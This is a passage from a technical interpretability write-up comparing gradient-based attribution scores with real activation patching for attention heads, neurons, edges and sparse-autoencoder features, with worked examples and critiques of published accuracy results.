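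The integrated gradients of a head's features and error term add up to the effect of patching the whole head, as they do at any site whose nodes all move together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced the method for network inputs, calls this property completeness. A sum over a few points satisfies it only approximately. Marks and colleagues evaluate the gradient at ten equally spaced points that include the source end of the path but not the base end. On the two-feature example, this rule would give an average slope of 0.45 instead of 0.5, so the scores would add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

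A feature's score on this joint path depends on which other nodes move with it. If the same head had a third feature with a shift of −1, s would go only from 0 to 1, with an average slope of 0.75. The first two features would then score 0.75 each and the third −0.75. The first feature's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 even though the feature itself has not changed. The third feature's score would understate its isolated effect, which is −1.25.

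Moving all of a layer's activations at once causes the same problem for heads. Marks and colleagues integrate in parallel over nodes that don't depend on one another, which would normally include all the heads in a layer. The scores of a head's features then add up to that head's share of the layer's joint effect, rather than the effect of moving that head alone.

### One threshold, nodes of different sizes

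A shared cutoff also causes a problem between a head and its own features. Suppose a head has a linear score of 1.0, made up of twenty features scoring 0.04 each and an error term scoring 0.2. A cutoff of 0.1 keeps the head and the error term but removes all twenty features, which together account for 80% of the head's score.

Keeping a fixed number of top-scoring nodes doesn't help. The head and the error term are the top two of the 22 candidates, and every other node in the model that scores between 0.04 and 1.0 also ranks above the features. Lowering the cutoff to 0.04 would include the features again, but it would also include every other head and error term that scores at least 0.04.

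Twenty active features is a realistic number, although published counts refer to whole layers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the attention dictionaries for ten of the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small average between 15 and 21 active features per token. The attention dictionaries of Marks and colleagues for Pythia-70M are much less sparse, with averages of 127 to 215. If that many features shared a score of 0.8 equally, each would get between 0.004 and 0.006. Scores are rarely so even, and a feature with half of a head's score would easily pass the cutoff. But which features pass a given cutoff depends on how sparse the dictionary is, and its trainer sets the sparsity with a penalty unrelated to the behaviour under study.

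A graph that keeps a head but only some of its features is also contradictory, because keeping the head leaves its whole output intact, while pruning a feature replaces part of that output. A mixed graph must therefore represent each head either as one node or through its features and error term. Adding the scores of both representations would count the head's effect twice. In the example, the 22 candidates have a total score of 2.0, although the head contributes only 1.0.

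### Large features inside a head that scores near zero

A head can also score below the cutoff when its features score well above it in magnitude. If one feature scores 1.00 and another −0.95, the head scores 0.05. A graph of heads then omits this head, although a graph of features would show two strong, opposing influences.

Two different situations produce these numbers. In one, the features cancel inside the activation. They point in nearly the same direction, and one becomes more active while the other becomes less active, so the head's output barely changes. For example, with the metric M(s) and shifts of +1 and −1, the linear scores are 1 and −1, and the isolated effects are 0.75 and −1.25. Patching the head has no effect, because its total shift is zero. The isolated effects are real, but they describe activations in which one feature has changed and the other has not, and the model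 doesn't produce such activations in either run. The pair may just be how the dictionary represents something that didn't change.

In the other situation, the head's output moves a lot and the cancellation occurs in M. One feature might raise the logit of "Mary" by 1.00 while the other raises the logit of "John" by 0.95, so the logit difference changes by only 0.05. A researcher who dropped this head because of its low score would miss two mechanisms that matter to the model's output. One of them would be visible with a different metric, such as the logit of "Mary" alone.

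The length of δ distinguishes the two. A δ that is short compared with the feature shifts suggests cancellation in the activation, and a long δ with a small score suggests cancellation in the metric. A quick check for either is to divide the absolute value of the head's score by the sum of the absolute values of its parts, where a low ratio indicates cancellation. The ratio is 1 for the head with twenty features and 0.05/1.95, or about 0.03, for the opposing pair. Zhang and Wang calculate a similar ratio for the quadratic terms that their selective correction leaves out, and get 0.64 for Pythia-410M, 0.43 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.20 for Gemma-2-2B. Those terms belong to different components, not to the features of one head, so these ratios only suggest that partial cancellation is common when researchers add signed quantities over many nodes.

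### Features that cut across heads

So far every feature has belonged to one head, so the two decompositions are nested. In actual attention dictionaries, a feature can span several heads. Kissane and colleagues concatenate the outputs of all the heads in a layer, which in GPT-2 Small gives a vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and train one dictionary on the result. They chose this design so that the dictionary could find features that several heads produce together.

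The evidence suggests that features spread over several heads are common. A study by He and colleagues found that about a quarter of the units their replacement layers learned are spread over more than one original head. In Pythia-160M, one unit that predicts a repeated "you" is split almost equally between two heads of the same layer. Heads also combine unrelated features. When Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, they found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related.

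For these dictionaries, the scores form a grid. Each direction d_i consists of one slice per head, and so does the error term. Multiplying a feature's shift by the dot product of its slice for head k with the gradient at that head gives the part of the score that the feature and the head have in common. With two heads and two features, an invented grid might be:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Score of the row |
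|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Feature B | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Error term | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Score of the column** | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The rows and the columns each add up to the linear score of the whole layer. A head's score includes only the part of each feature's score that passes through that head, and a feature can have a positive effect on the answer through one head and a negative effect through another. A researcher can draw a graph from the rows, the columns or the single cells of this grid, but combining some rows with some columns counts each cell where they cross twice.

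Kissane and colleagues relate features to heads in two ways, but neither gives the entries of the grid. The first divides the length of a feature's slice for one head by the summed lengths of all its slices. This ratio uses only the weights and can't be negative, so it can't show that Feature B works against the answer through Head 1. The second splits the input to a feature into one contribution from each head. This split is exact before the dictionary's ReLU, but it shows which heads switch the feature on, while the linear score concerns what happens afterward.

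A researcher can recover an exact sum for one head by replacing only that head's 64 numbers in the concatenated vector, running the dictionary again and recording how every feature and the error term change. By the definition of the error term, those changes add up to the head's shift, so their scores add up to the head's score. However, they are not the changes between the base and source runs. Suppose a feature becomes active only when its total input exceeds 1, and two heads each add 0.6 to this input, which starts at 0. Patching both heads gives the feature an activation of 0.2, but patching either one alone leaves it at zero. In the one-head calculations, the error term has to account for the missing feature.

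Marks and colleagues train their attention dictionaries after the model has added the heads' contributions together, so their feature directions have no slices. There is therefore no grid, and only the layer total can be compared with the heads.

### The same effect at two depths

A head adds its output to the residual stream, and a dictionary for the residual stream at a later layer will represent some of that output. If the head's score is 1.0 and the residual features that carry its contribution also score 1.0, the graph shows the same effect at two points in the model.

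*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the output equals the sum of the leaf nodes' scores when every edge between active features is linear. The paper makes the edges linear by replacing the MLPs with transcoders and holding the attention weights fixed. Leaf nodes are those with no inputs: the embedding features, the position embedding and the error terms. A node's score is its activation multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. For example, if a leaf has an activation of 1, the next node is twice the leaf and the output is three times that node, the output is 6. The leaf scores 1 × 6 = 6 and the middle node scores 2 × 3 = 6, so adding both scores would count the same contribution twice and give 12.

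In a linear graph, the scores of the nodes in any cut add up to the output. A cut is a set of nodes that every path from the leaves to the output crosses exactly once. Ge and colleagues get a convenient cut by writing the residual stream at one point as the sum of everything that earlier layers added to it, with one dictionary for each contribution, so that each piece has a single origin. Marks and colleagues place nodes at attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Some of these nodes lie downstream of others, so the scores in one of their graphs don't add up to a fraction of the total effect. Their summary diagrams shade each group of features by its summed score, but this sum is reliable only when no node in the group lies downstream of another.

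Even complete cuts can have different total linear scores in an unmodified model. The two features that shift s have a total score of 2. The final node, M, has a score of 1, because its derivative with respect to itself is 1 and its shift is the true change, which is 1. Both totals estimate the same difference between the runs, but the estimate at s linearizes an additional nonlinear step. Linear scores from early layers can therefore be systematically larger or smaller than scores from late layers. This discrepancy affects any comparison of an early head with a late feature, regardless of their grain.

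### Different replacements and different gradients

The identity also holds only if the head's score and its features' scores use the same kind of replacement. Marks and colleagues use source-run values when they have a pair of prompts and zeros when they have only one prompt. Suppose a feature's activation is 2.0 in the base run and 1.8 in the source run, and its derivative is 0.5. Its score is −0.1 with the source-run replacement and −1.0 with zero. In a graph that patched heads from the source run but zeroed features, this feature's score would be ten times too large in magnitude.

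Using zero everywhere doesn't fully solve the problem, because the dictionary has a bias. Setting the head's output to zero removes Σ f_i d_i + b + ε, so

head score = Σ (feature scores) + error score − g·b

The bias b has to be its own node, or the sum is wrong by g·b. Mean ablation avoids this. The head's average output and its output on each prompt both contain b exactly once, so b cancels, as it does in a source-run patch.

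Every node also has to use the same gradient or the same substitute for it. The proof works with RelP's propagation coefficient in place of g, as long as the features and the head receive it from the same backward pass. Because GradDrop adds absolute values, the scores of a head's parts can sum to more than the head's own score, but never less. The AtP* repair makes a query's score a nonlinear function of δ, so the scores for the pieces of a query generally don't sum to the score for the whole query.

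### Whether dividing the scores helps

An obvious response to the threshold problem is to divide each score by some measure of the node's size. To compare possible measures, suppose that each of the twenty features in the earlier example has a shift of length 1, the error term has a shift of length 4, and all these shifts are at right angles to one another. The head's shift then has length √(20 + 16) = 6.

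| Score | Head | One feature | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Per dimension | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| Per unit of shift | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| As a share of the head's score | 100% | 4% | 20% |

Dividing each score by the number of dimensions ranks the features first, but the result is the average contribution of a coordinate, which has no clear causal meaning. In GPT-2 Small, a head's output has 64 coordinates before a matrix maps it into the residual stream and 768 afterward. The linear score is the same at both points because the map is linear, but the score per dimension is 12 times smaller after the mapping.

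The score per unit of shift is the slope of M in the direction in which the node moved. It measures sensitivity, so a feature whose activation hardly changed can outrank one that caused most of the effect. The per-unit scores of a head's parts don't sum to the head's per-unit score, because the lengths of their shifts don't sum to the length of the head's shift. The per-unit score also varies with the scale of a model's activations. Zhang and Wang report a median head shift of 0.73 for GPT-2 and 4.81 for Gemma-2-2B, so a cutoff chosen for one model wouldn't work for the other.

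Shares of the head's score are more useful within a head. They show which features account for the head's linear score, and they add up to 100%. But they can't rank features from different heads, because 4% of an important head's score may be larger than 90% of a minor head's. They also become absurd when large feature scores nearly cancel, as with the opposing pair above, whose shares would be 2,000% and −1,900%.

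A Shapley-style share divides a joint effect instead of a linear score. Each node's share is the change in M when that node is added, averaged over all orders of adding the nodes. In the two-feature example, whichever feature is added first contributes 0.75 and the other contributes 0.25, so each has a share of 0.5. Integrated gradients along the joint path gives the same shares here and whenever M is quadratic, because both methods divide each interaction equally. For M = x²y, with x and y both going from 0 to 1, neither change has any effect alone, so the Shapley shares are ½ each, but the joint path gives ⅔ to x and ⅓ to y.

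Integrated gradients and Shapley values both have a history in economics, where they divide the cost of a shared project among its users. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies integrated gradients with Aumann–Shapley cost sharing. The two methods share several formal properties, including a version of the rescaling property, so neither depends on the units of an activation (*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, 2011). But exact Shapley values take far more computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the work as growing with 2 to the power of the number of nodes, which means about 2.1 million combinations for twenty features and an error term. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends integrated gradients to internal neurons, also treats the Shapley version as computationally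 infeasible.

Shapley shares have a more basic defect for comparing grains, which is that a head's share can differ from the sum of its features' shares. Let M = xyz, where x and y are the features of Head 1, z is the output of Head 2, and all three go from 0 to 1. With x, y and z as nodes, each has a Shapley share of ⅓, so the features of Head 1 have ⅔ between them. With the two heads as nodes, each has a share of ½, although the model and the patch are the same. Integrated gradients along the common path give Head 1 a score of ⅔ in both cases. They remain additive across grains because the path doesn't depend on how the researcher divides the model into nodes.

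Linear scores, isolated effects and path scores are all in units of M, so none of the divisions is needed to put heads and features in the same units. A linear score of 0.4 for a head is directly comparable with a summed linear score of 0.4 for ten features, provided that the two sets share a metric, base run, replacement and gradient, and that neither contains or feeds into the other. For path scores, the path must also be the same.

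The comparison doesn't determine how many nodes to use for an effect. In the example, the head accounts for a score of 1.0 with one node, while the dictionary needs 21 nodes to account for the same amount. Selecting by score per node will therefore always favor the head. A researcher who wants a mixed graph has to decide how much a readable feature is worth relative to an opaque head, because the gradient contains no information about that.

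## Tests against real patching for heads, neurons and the edges between them

The Taylor expansion gives the form of a linear score's error, but not its size in a real model. Researchers measure the size by comparing the linear score with the isolated effect for the same nodes. For heads and edges, they report correlations from 0.35 to 0.98. The studies cover different parts of different models and measure accuracy in different ways.

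### Edges in a four-layer model

Syed and colleagues published an early comparison, for edges. To patch the edge from an earlier node u to a later node v, a researcher replaces u's contribution to v's input with its source-run value, while every other part of the model still receives u's base-run output. The linear score of the edge is

(u_source − u_base)·∂M/∂v_in

where v_in is the input to v. Because v_in is a sum of earlier outputs, every edge into v has the same gradient, so each edge needs only one more dot product after the backward pass. In edge attribution patching, Syed and colleagues average the absolute values of these scores over prompt pairs.

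They checked the scores on a four-layer attention-only transformer that completes Python docstrings, the text that documents a function. The model is small enough to patch every edge. A linear fit predicting the isolated effects from the linear scores had an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. They concluded that the linear score makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

The slope of 0.531 doesn't establish that the linear scores are twice as large as the isolated effects. In a least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02. The effects are therefore about as spread out as the scores, whereas a uniform doubling would make the ratio 0.5. The slope is low because the correlation is weak. Fitting the line in the other direction also gives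 a low slope, 0.27/0.531 or about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the scores are half as large as the effects.

A second experiment gives better evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the edge with the largest score from its base value to its source value and plotted the metric. The curve was concave, changing quickly at first and then levelling off, like M(s) = s − s²/4. The other outliers they examined had the same shape. Some overestimation is expected among the top-scoring edges, because selecting the largest scores favours edges whose scores are inflated by error. But R² depends mainly on the largest values, so the low R² means the linear score was wrong about edges that matter.

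Syed and colleagues nevertheless found that graphs pruned with these scores matched known circuits well. This comparison tests the graph as a whole. They recommend pruning with linear scores first, then refining the remaining graph with real patching.

### The number of patches needed

Kramár and colleagues base their accuracy measure on patching nodes in order of their linear scores. They count the compute needed to find the K most important nodes, which is the compute for the scores plus one patch for each node up to and including the last of those K. With a perfect ordering, K patches are enough. If the seventh most important node is in 27th place, finding the top seven takes at least 27 patches. A single important node with a low score can therefore multiply the number of patches needed, while an unimportant node with a high score adds only one.

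Kramár and colleagues compare methods with a single number. They average the cost over all values of K on a logarithmic scale, weighting each K by 1/K so that the many large values don't dominate, and divide the result by the cost of a perfect ordering.

The researchers tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used two sets of nodes, each covering every token: the query, key, value and output of every attention head, and the output of every MLP neuron. They reported the sets separately because they expected head components and individual neurons to have effects of different sizes, so their results don't show how well a single list of heads and neurons would work.

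Linear scores beat every alternative they tried:

- patching nodes in random order
- patching random subsets and inferring each node's effect from the subsets that contain it
- patching fixed blocks of nodes, then searching the blocks with the largest effects.

AtP* improved on plain linear scores. In Pythia-12B, many of the worst omissions were queries and keys, and the softmax repair corrected most of them. Finding 90% of the important nodes took much less compute than finding all of them, so the scores missed only a small minority. The results were only somewhat worse for two unrelated passages of text than for carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few sets of prompts, because measuring the isolated effects takes a lot of compute.

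They also propose a check for omissions that doesn't require patching every node. It has four steps:

1. Choose many random subsets of nodes and measure the joint effect of patching each subset.
2. For each node outside the top K, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
3. Use a one-sided t-test to find the smallest effect size that the data rule out for that node.
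4. Take the largest of these limits as a bound on what the linear scores could have missed.

The second step estimates an isolated effect only if effects roughly add up, so strong interactions can make the estimate misleading. In one example, computing the bound soon turned up the largest effect outside the top 1,024 nodes. In another, the scores had missed no large effects, and the bound kept falling as the sample grew.

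The cost measure uses only the order of the nodes, so a method whose estimates were all three times the true effects would get a perfect result. Those estimates would be fine for choosing a fixed number of nodes but not for applying a threshold of 0.1.

### Errors on the most important heads

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors by comparing linear scores with isolated effects for every attention head in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. They swapped the names in the IOI prompts. For factual prompts and a greater-than task, in which the model must complete a later year, they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one.

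Their main measure, top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error of the scores for the five heads with the largest isolated effects, divided by the range of isolated effects over all heads. The result is a percentage of that range, not of each head's own effect. If the isolated effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the errors on the top five average 0.18, the top-5 relative error is 18%.

| Model and task | Linear score | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
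|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

The first three rows fit the Taylor account well. Adding the quadratic term removes part of the error, and taking five smaller steps removes most of the rest. In Pythia-410M on IOI, however, the quadratic term overshoots and more than doubles the error. Taking five steps there improves only modestly on the plain linear score.

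The factual rows are harder to explain. Integrated gradients along a path that moves only one head should converge on that head's isolated effect. On Gemma-2-2B, this method and the five-step correction agree to within 0.1 percentage points, yet both remain about 40% away from the measured effects. On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, the error rose from 17.26% to 18.47% when the number of path steps increased from 10 to 35. An error caused by approximating the path should shrink with more steps, so much of the remaining error may have another source, such as a difference between the intervention the patching code performed and the one the gradients describe. Zhang and Wang don't explain why the path method is so far from the exact values. Until someone does, the 51.71% for Gemma-2-2B isn't a reliable measure of how nonlinear the model is.

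How accurate the scores look also depends on the error measure. For the heads of Pythia-410M on factual prompts, one correction reduced the median relative error over all heads and prompts from 4.1% to 1.1%, but reduced the top-5 error only from 68.65% to 65.58%. Zhang and Wang write that one correction reduces top-5 error by 72 to 90% for attention heads, but those percentages match their results for medians. In the table, top-5 error falls by 34% for GPT-2 on IOI, 57% for Llama and 17% for Gemma. The correction evidently reduces error more for a typical head than for the heads a graph is most likely to include.

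The better method can depend on which of the two measures is used. On Pythia-410M with factual prompts, GIM reduced the error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6% in one comparison but increased the top-5 error from 68.65% to 75.07% in another.

### Neurons before and after their nonlinearity

The linear score of a neuron's input can be badly wrong even when the score of its output, for the same patch, is exact. If a GELU neuron's input goes from −2 to 2, its output goes from −0.05 to 1.95, a change of 2.00. If M rises by one for each unit of output, the score at the output is also 2.00, which is exactly right. But the slope of GELU at −2 is about −0.085, so the score at the input is 4 × −0.085 = −0.34, which has the wrong sign.

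Zhang and Wang's median errors for Pythia-410M show how much this matters:

| Node | Linear score | After one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron input | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron output | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Whole residual stream at one layer and token | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The linear score is more accurate when computed at a neuron's output than when corrected at its input, and computing it there takes no second derivative. This also holds in Pythia-2.8B, where the error was 6.2% for the uncorrected score at the output and 15.6% for the corrected score at the input. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend the plain linear score for neuron outputs.

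Nanda expected linear scores to work worse for very large nodes, as did Kramár and colleagues, and the residual-stream result supports them. The outputs of whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a similar median error of 45.6%. Heads and neurons, however, had almost the same typical error, although a head's output in Pythia-410M contains 64 numbers and a neuron's contains one. This is encouraging for graphs that mix the two, provided that the neurons are scored at their outputs. Whole MLP layers would be a poor addition to such a graph unless the researcher patched them directly.

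### A misplaced head in GPT-2

L4H11 is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. Over Zhang and Wang's 50 IOI prompts, its isolated effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Its linear score is 0.174, which ranks 27th.

The error is 0.765 − 0.174 = 0.591. One correction adds 0.230, which raises the estimate to 0.404 and moves the head to 12th place. The remaining 0.361 comes from terms of third order and above, which together are larger than the quadratic term. The reliability score is 0.230/0.174, or 1.32, well above the suggested cutoff of 0.3, so a researcher could have used it to identify the head's estimate as unreliable. Zhang and Wang attribute the underestimate to a large shift, which they consider typical of heads with large activations in the clean run.

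They call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, meaning one that attends from a repeated word to its first occurrence. The label is doubtful because they support it with a diagonal attention pattern, which a head that always attends to the preceding token would also produce. The error in the head's score is the same whether or not the label is right.

The error has a direct effect on pruning:

| Heads kept | Correct heads, linear score | Correct heads, after one correction |
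|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 15 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 26 | 25 | 26 |

The linear score ranks L4H11 27th, so it must be the one missing head when the graph keeps 15, 20 or 26 heads. The correction moves it up to 12th, so it must also be the head still missing from the corrected top ten.

The mistake barely affects Kendall's τ, which measures the whole ranking. τ is the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Moving L4H11 from 27th to seventh place takes it past 20 heads, which changes τ by at most 40/10,296, or about 0.004. Zhang and Wang report a τ of 0.568 for GPT-2's linear scores on IOI and 0.567 after correction, although the correction improves the list at every cutoff in the table.

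The difference is larger for Gemma-2-2B. Its τ was higher for factual prompts (0.72) than for IOI (0.65), but the linear score found only 47% of the top five heads on factual prompts, against 87% on IOI. Part of the reason may be that the overlap appears to be an average over individual prompts, while τ uses scores that Zhang and Wang first averaged over prompts. The unexplained error on factual prompts may also contribute. Still, the higher τ alone doesn't show that the factual graph is more trustworthy.

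### A correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.60

The largest model on which linear scores have been compared directly with patching is Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied whether heads whose outputs resemble human brain activity are also important for completing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA. They needed importance scores for 17 models, so they used linear scores for most of them and checked the method on Llama-3.1-70B.

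The source activation was each head's average output over intact prompts, and the base prompts had the pattern scrambled. The metric was the probability of the correct answer. Linear scores and measured effects had a Pearson correlation of .983, but their Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, was .60. The two rankings shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

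The two correlations are compatible if a few heads have large effects and most have almost none. Six invented heads are enough to show it:

| Head | Isolated effect | Linear score | Rank by effect | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.00 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 0.00 | 0.03 | 6 | 3 |

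The Pearson correlation is .998, because A and B account for nearly all the variation and their scores are close to their effects. The Spearman correlation is only .43, because the scores rank the other four heads in reverse order. No error in the table exceeds 0.05. Keeping the two highest-scoring heads would give the correct graph, but keeping three would include F, which has no effect, and leave out C.

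The same thing happens near the cutoff for any graph. A node crosses the threshold when its error is larger than the distance between its isolated effect and the threshold. The largest effects are usually far above the threshold, so even a substantial error leaves those nodes in place. Near the threshold, many nodes may have similar effects, so small errors can swap one for another. The overlaps in Llama-3.1-70B correspond to one wrong head in the top 20, five in the top 50 and 13 or 14 in the top 150. L4H11 is a less common case, in which the error is large enough to remove a node that belongs well inside the graph.

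Pinier and colleagues conclude that linear scores are good enough for choosing the most important heads, but that their complete rankings aren't interchangeable with those from patching. They caution that a check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy for the other 16.

The measures in these studies reward different things:

| Measure | What has most influence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
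| Pearson correlation, R² of a fitted line | nodes with the largest effects or scores | an error that multiplies every score by the same number |
| Spearman correlation, Kendall's τ | the order of all nodes, including the many with little effect | the size of any effect |
| Overlap of the top K | which nodes are on each side of the cutoff | whether a misplaced node was a near miss |
| Patches needed to find the top K | the important node with the lowest score | the size of the scores |
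| Top-5 relative error | errors on the five largest effects | unimportant nodes with high scores |
| Median relative error | a typical node, which may have little effect | large errors on a minority of nodes |

For a graph with a fixed number of nodes, the most relevant measure is the overlap at that number. A graph with an absolute threshold also needs scores of the right size, which neither correlation measures. If every score were twice the isolated effect, both correlations would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.1 would keep every node with an effect above 0.05.

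### Correcting many scores with a few patches

Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors that would let researchers correct nodes' scores without patching them. On a single prompt, the errors of different neurons often have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, the errors of at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer shared a sign in 43% of cases on IOI, 51% on factual prompts and 47% on subject–verb agreement.

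Their method, Guided-AP, uses the shared sign to correct the linear scores. For each layer, it patches 64 neurons drawn evenly from low to high linear scores and takes the median of their errors. It then patches the 192 neurons with the largest scores among the rest, and adds the median error to the score of every unpatched neuron. In total, it patches 256 of a layer's 14,336 neurons.

Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual prompts and 20% on agreement, compared with patching only the highest scorers for the same running time. The reductions in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B ranged from 11% to 24%. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead of an even sample, the error on IOI in Gemma nearly doubled, because those neurons aren't representative of the rest.

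The plain linear scores of Gemma's neurons were already accurate, with a summed absolute error of only 1.4 to 1.8% of the summed absolute effects, and both Guided-AP and simple patching found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. A constant correction also can't change the order of two unpatched neurons whose scores have the same sign before and after the correction. It can move neurons across an absolute threshold, but it won't recover a neuron that the linear score ranked too low among similar ones.

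Zhang and colleagues' timings on Gemma also weaken the case for Hessian corrections of individual nodes. On IOI, a five-step correction of 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds and left no approximation error. Patches run efficiently in large batches. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 patches. These times depend on the hardware and the code, and the shared Hessian-vector product would be much faster.

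Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. When Zhang and colleagues split their calibration prompts for two Qwen models into halves, the heads' errors in one half correlated with their errors in the other at 0.57 to 0.81 over three tasks. Averaging a head's score over more prompts therefore won't remove all of its error, but a researcher can estimate the recurring part from a few prompts and add it to later averages.

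After 1,600 patches spread over 50 factual prompts, the correction reduced the error of the heads' average scores by 75 to 79% on 100 new factual prompts, without patching any of the new ones. On IOI, it increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B and by about 5% in Qwen3-8B. A correction improves an average score only if it has the same sign as the score's error and is less than twice as large. For an error of 0.02, a correction of 0.03 leaves an error of 0.01, but a correction of 0.05 leaves one of 0.03. Guided-AP patches a head on the prompts where its linear score is large, and the score's average error on those prompts can differ from its average error over all prompts. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure on Qwen2.5 consistent with this selection bias.

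A lower average error doesn't guarantee a better graph. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a variant that learns from estimates of curvature reduced the mean absolute error by 11%, but the share of the ten most important heads it found fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

For pruning, it is better to use some patches on heads that score just below the cutoff. In the GPT-2 example, the 20 most important heads are all among the 27 with the highest linear scores. Patching those 27 and sorting them by their isolated effects would recover all 20, including L4H11, without a correction formula.

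## Tests against real interventions for dictionary features

The available tests suggest that linear scores are very accurate for a single dictionary feature when the change is of ordinary size and the feature isn't in an early layer. They are less accurate when a researcher changes the feature at every token, pushes it far beyond its usual activation or ablates many features together.

Patching a feature's coefficient, like patching a head's output, adds no nonlinearity at the site itself. Zhang and Wang mention the dictionary's encoder, which computes the coefficients, as a possible extra source of curvature. In a test on one feature, though, the encoder only determines the feature's value in each run, and therefore the shift. The encoder matters more when measuring one feature's effect on later features.

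### Features and heads in GPT-2 Small

Zhang and Wang tested features on the IOI task, using public dictionaries with 24,576 features each for the residual stream entering layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small. They compared linear scores with isolated effects on the log-probability of the correct name, over 50 prompts:

| Residual stream | Effects tested | Correlation with isolated effects | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error after one correction |
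|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 2,476 | 0.9999 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 |
| Layer 9 | 2,500 | 0.9996 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 |

An error of 0.000669 in the log-probability corresponds to an error of less than 0.07% in the probability. The second-order correction removes 81.5% of the error at layer 5 and 85.5% at layer 9. The counts are probably of feature and prompt pairs, since 2,500 is exactly 50 per prompt, which suggests that the test kept at most 50 features for each prompt.

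The results for heads on the same task look much worse. The linear scores of the five most important heads were off by an average of 18% of the range of effects, and the score of L4H11 was 0.591 too low. That error is almost 900 times the mean error for layer 9 features, but this ratio compares one of the worst heads with an average feature.

A fair comparison would need the same measure for both. Top-5 relative error depends on the nodes with the largest effects, whereas the mean absolute error for features covers every feature whose effect exceeds 0.00000001. If most of those effects are tiny, most of the errors will be tiny too, even if the approximation is poor. Zhang and Wang don't report the distribution of effects or the errors on the five most important features.

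The correlations have a similar weakness. With a correlation of 0.9996, points typically lie about 2.8% of the effects' standard deviation from the best-fitting line, so the correlation gives almost no information about the order of features whose effects are smaller than that distance. The rank correlation for features could be much lower, as it was for attention heads in Pinier and colleagues' study.

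In another experiment, Zhang and Wang replaced the subject of a factual prompt, for instance changing the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, and found a mean absolute error of 0.0034 in the log-probability for GPT-2's heads. This is five times the error for features at layer 9 and about 70 times the error for features at layer 5. The error measure is the same here for heads and features, but the tasks differ, and a whole head will usually have a larger effect than one feature. The results give reason to expect more accurate scores for features than for heads, but they don't establish how much more accurate.

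### Early layers in Pythia-70M

Both dictionaries in the GPT-2 test came from the middle or later part of the model. Marks and colleagues checked linear scores throughout Pythia-70M and found that they accurately estimated the isolated effects of features and error terms, except in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, where the scores were too small.

An underestimate means M changes faster later in the shift than at its start, as it did for the saturated attention head. Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest why early layers might be difficult. In GPT-2, they estimated how quickly the Hessian changes as a head's activation moves. The median was 0.065 in layer 0, between 0.001 and 0.002 in the middle layers and 0.0001 in the last layer. Gemma-2-2B showed no comparable trend, so early layers may not be a problem in every model.

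Marks and colleagues report that integrated gradients significantly improved the estimates for these early nodes, and they used the method for the rest of their experiments. Their formula moves a node's own activation in a straight line between its values on the two prompts, with ten points along the line. It doesn't blend the input embeddings, as EAP-IG does. (The printed formula also adds the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which is presumably a slip.)

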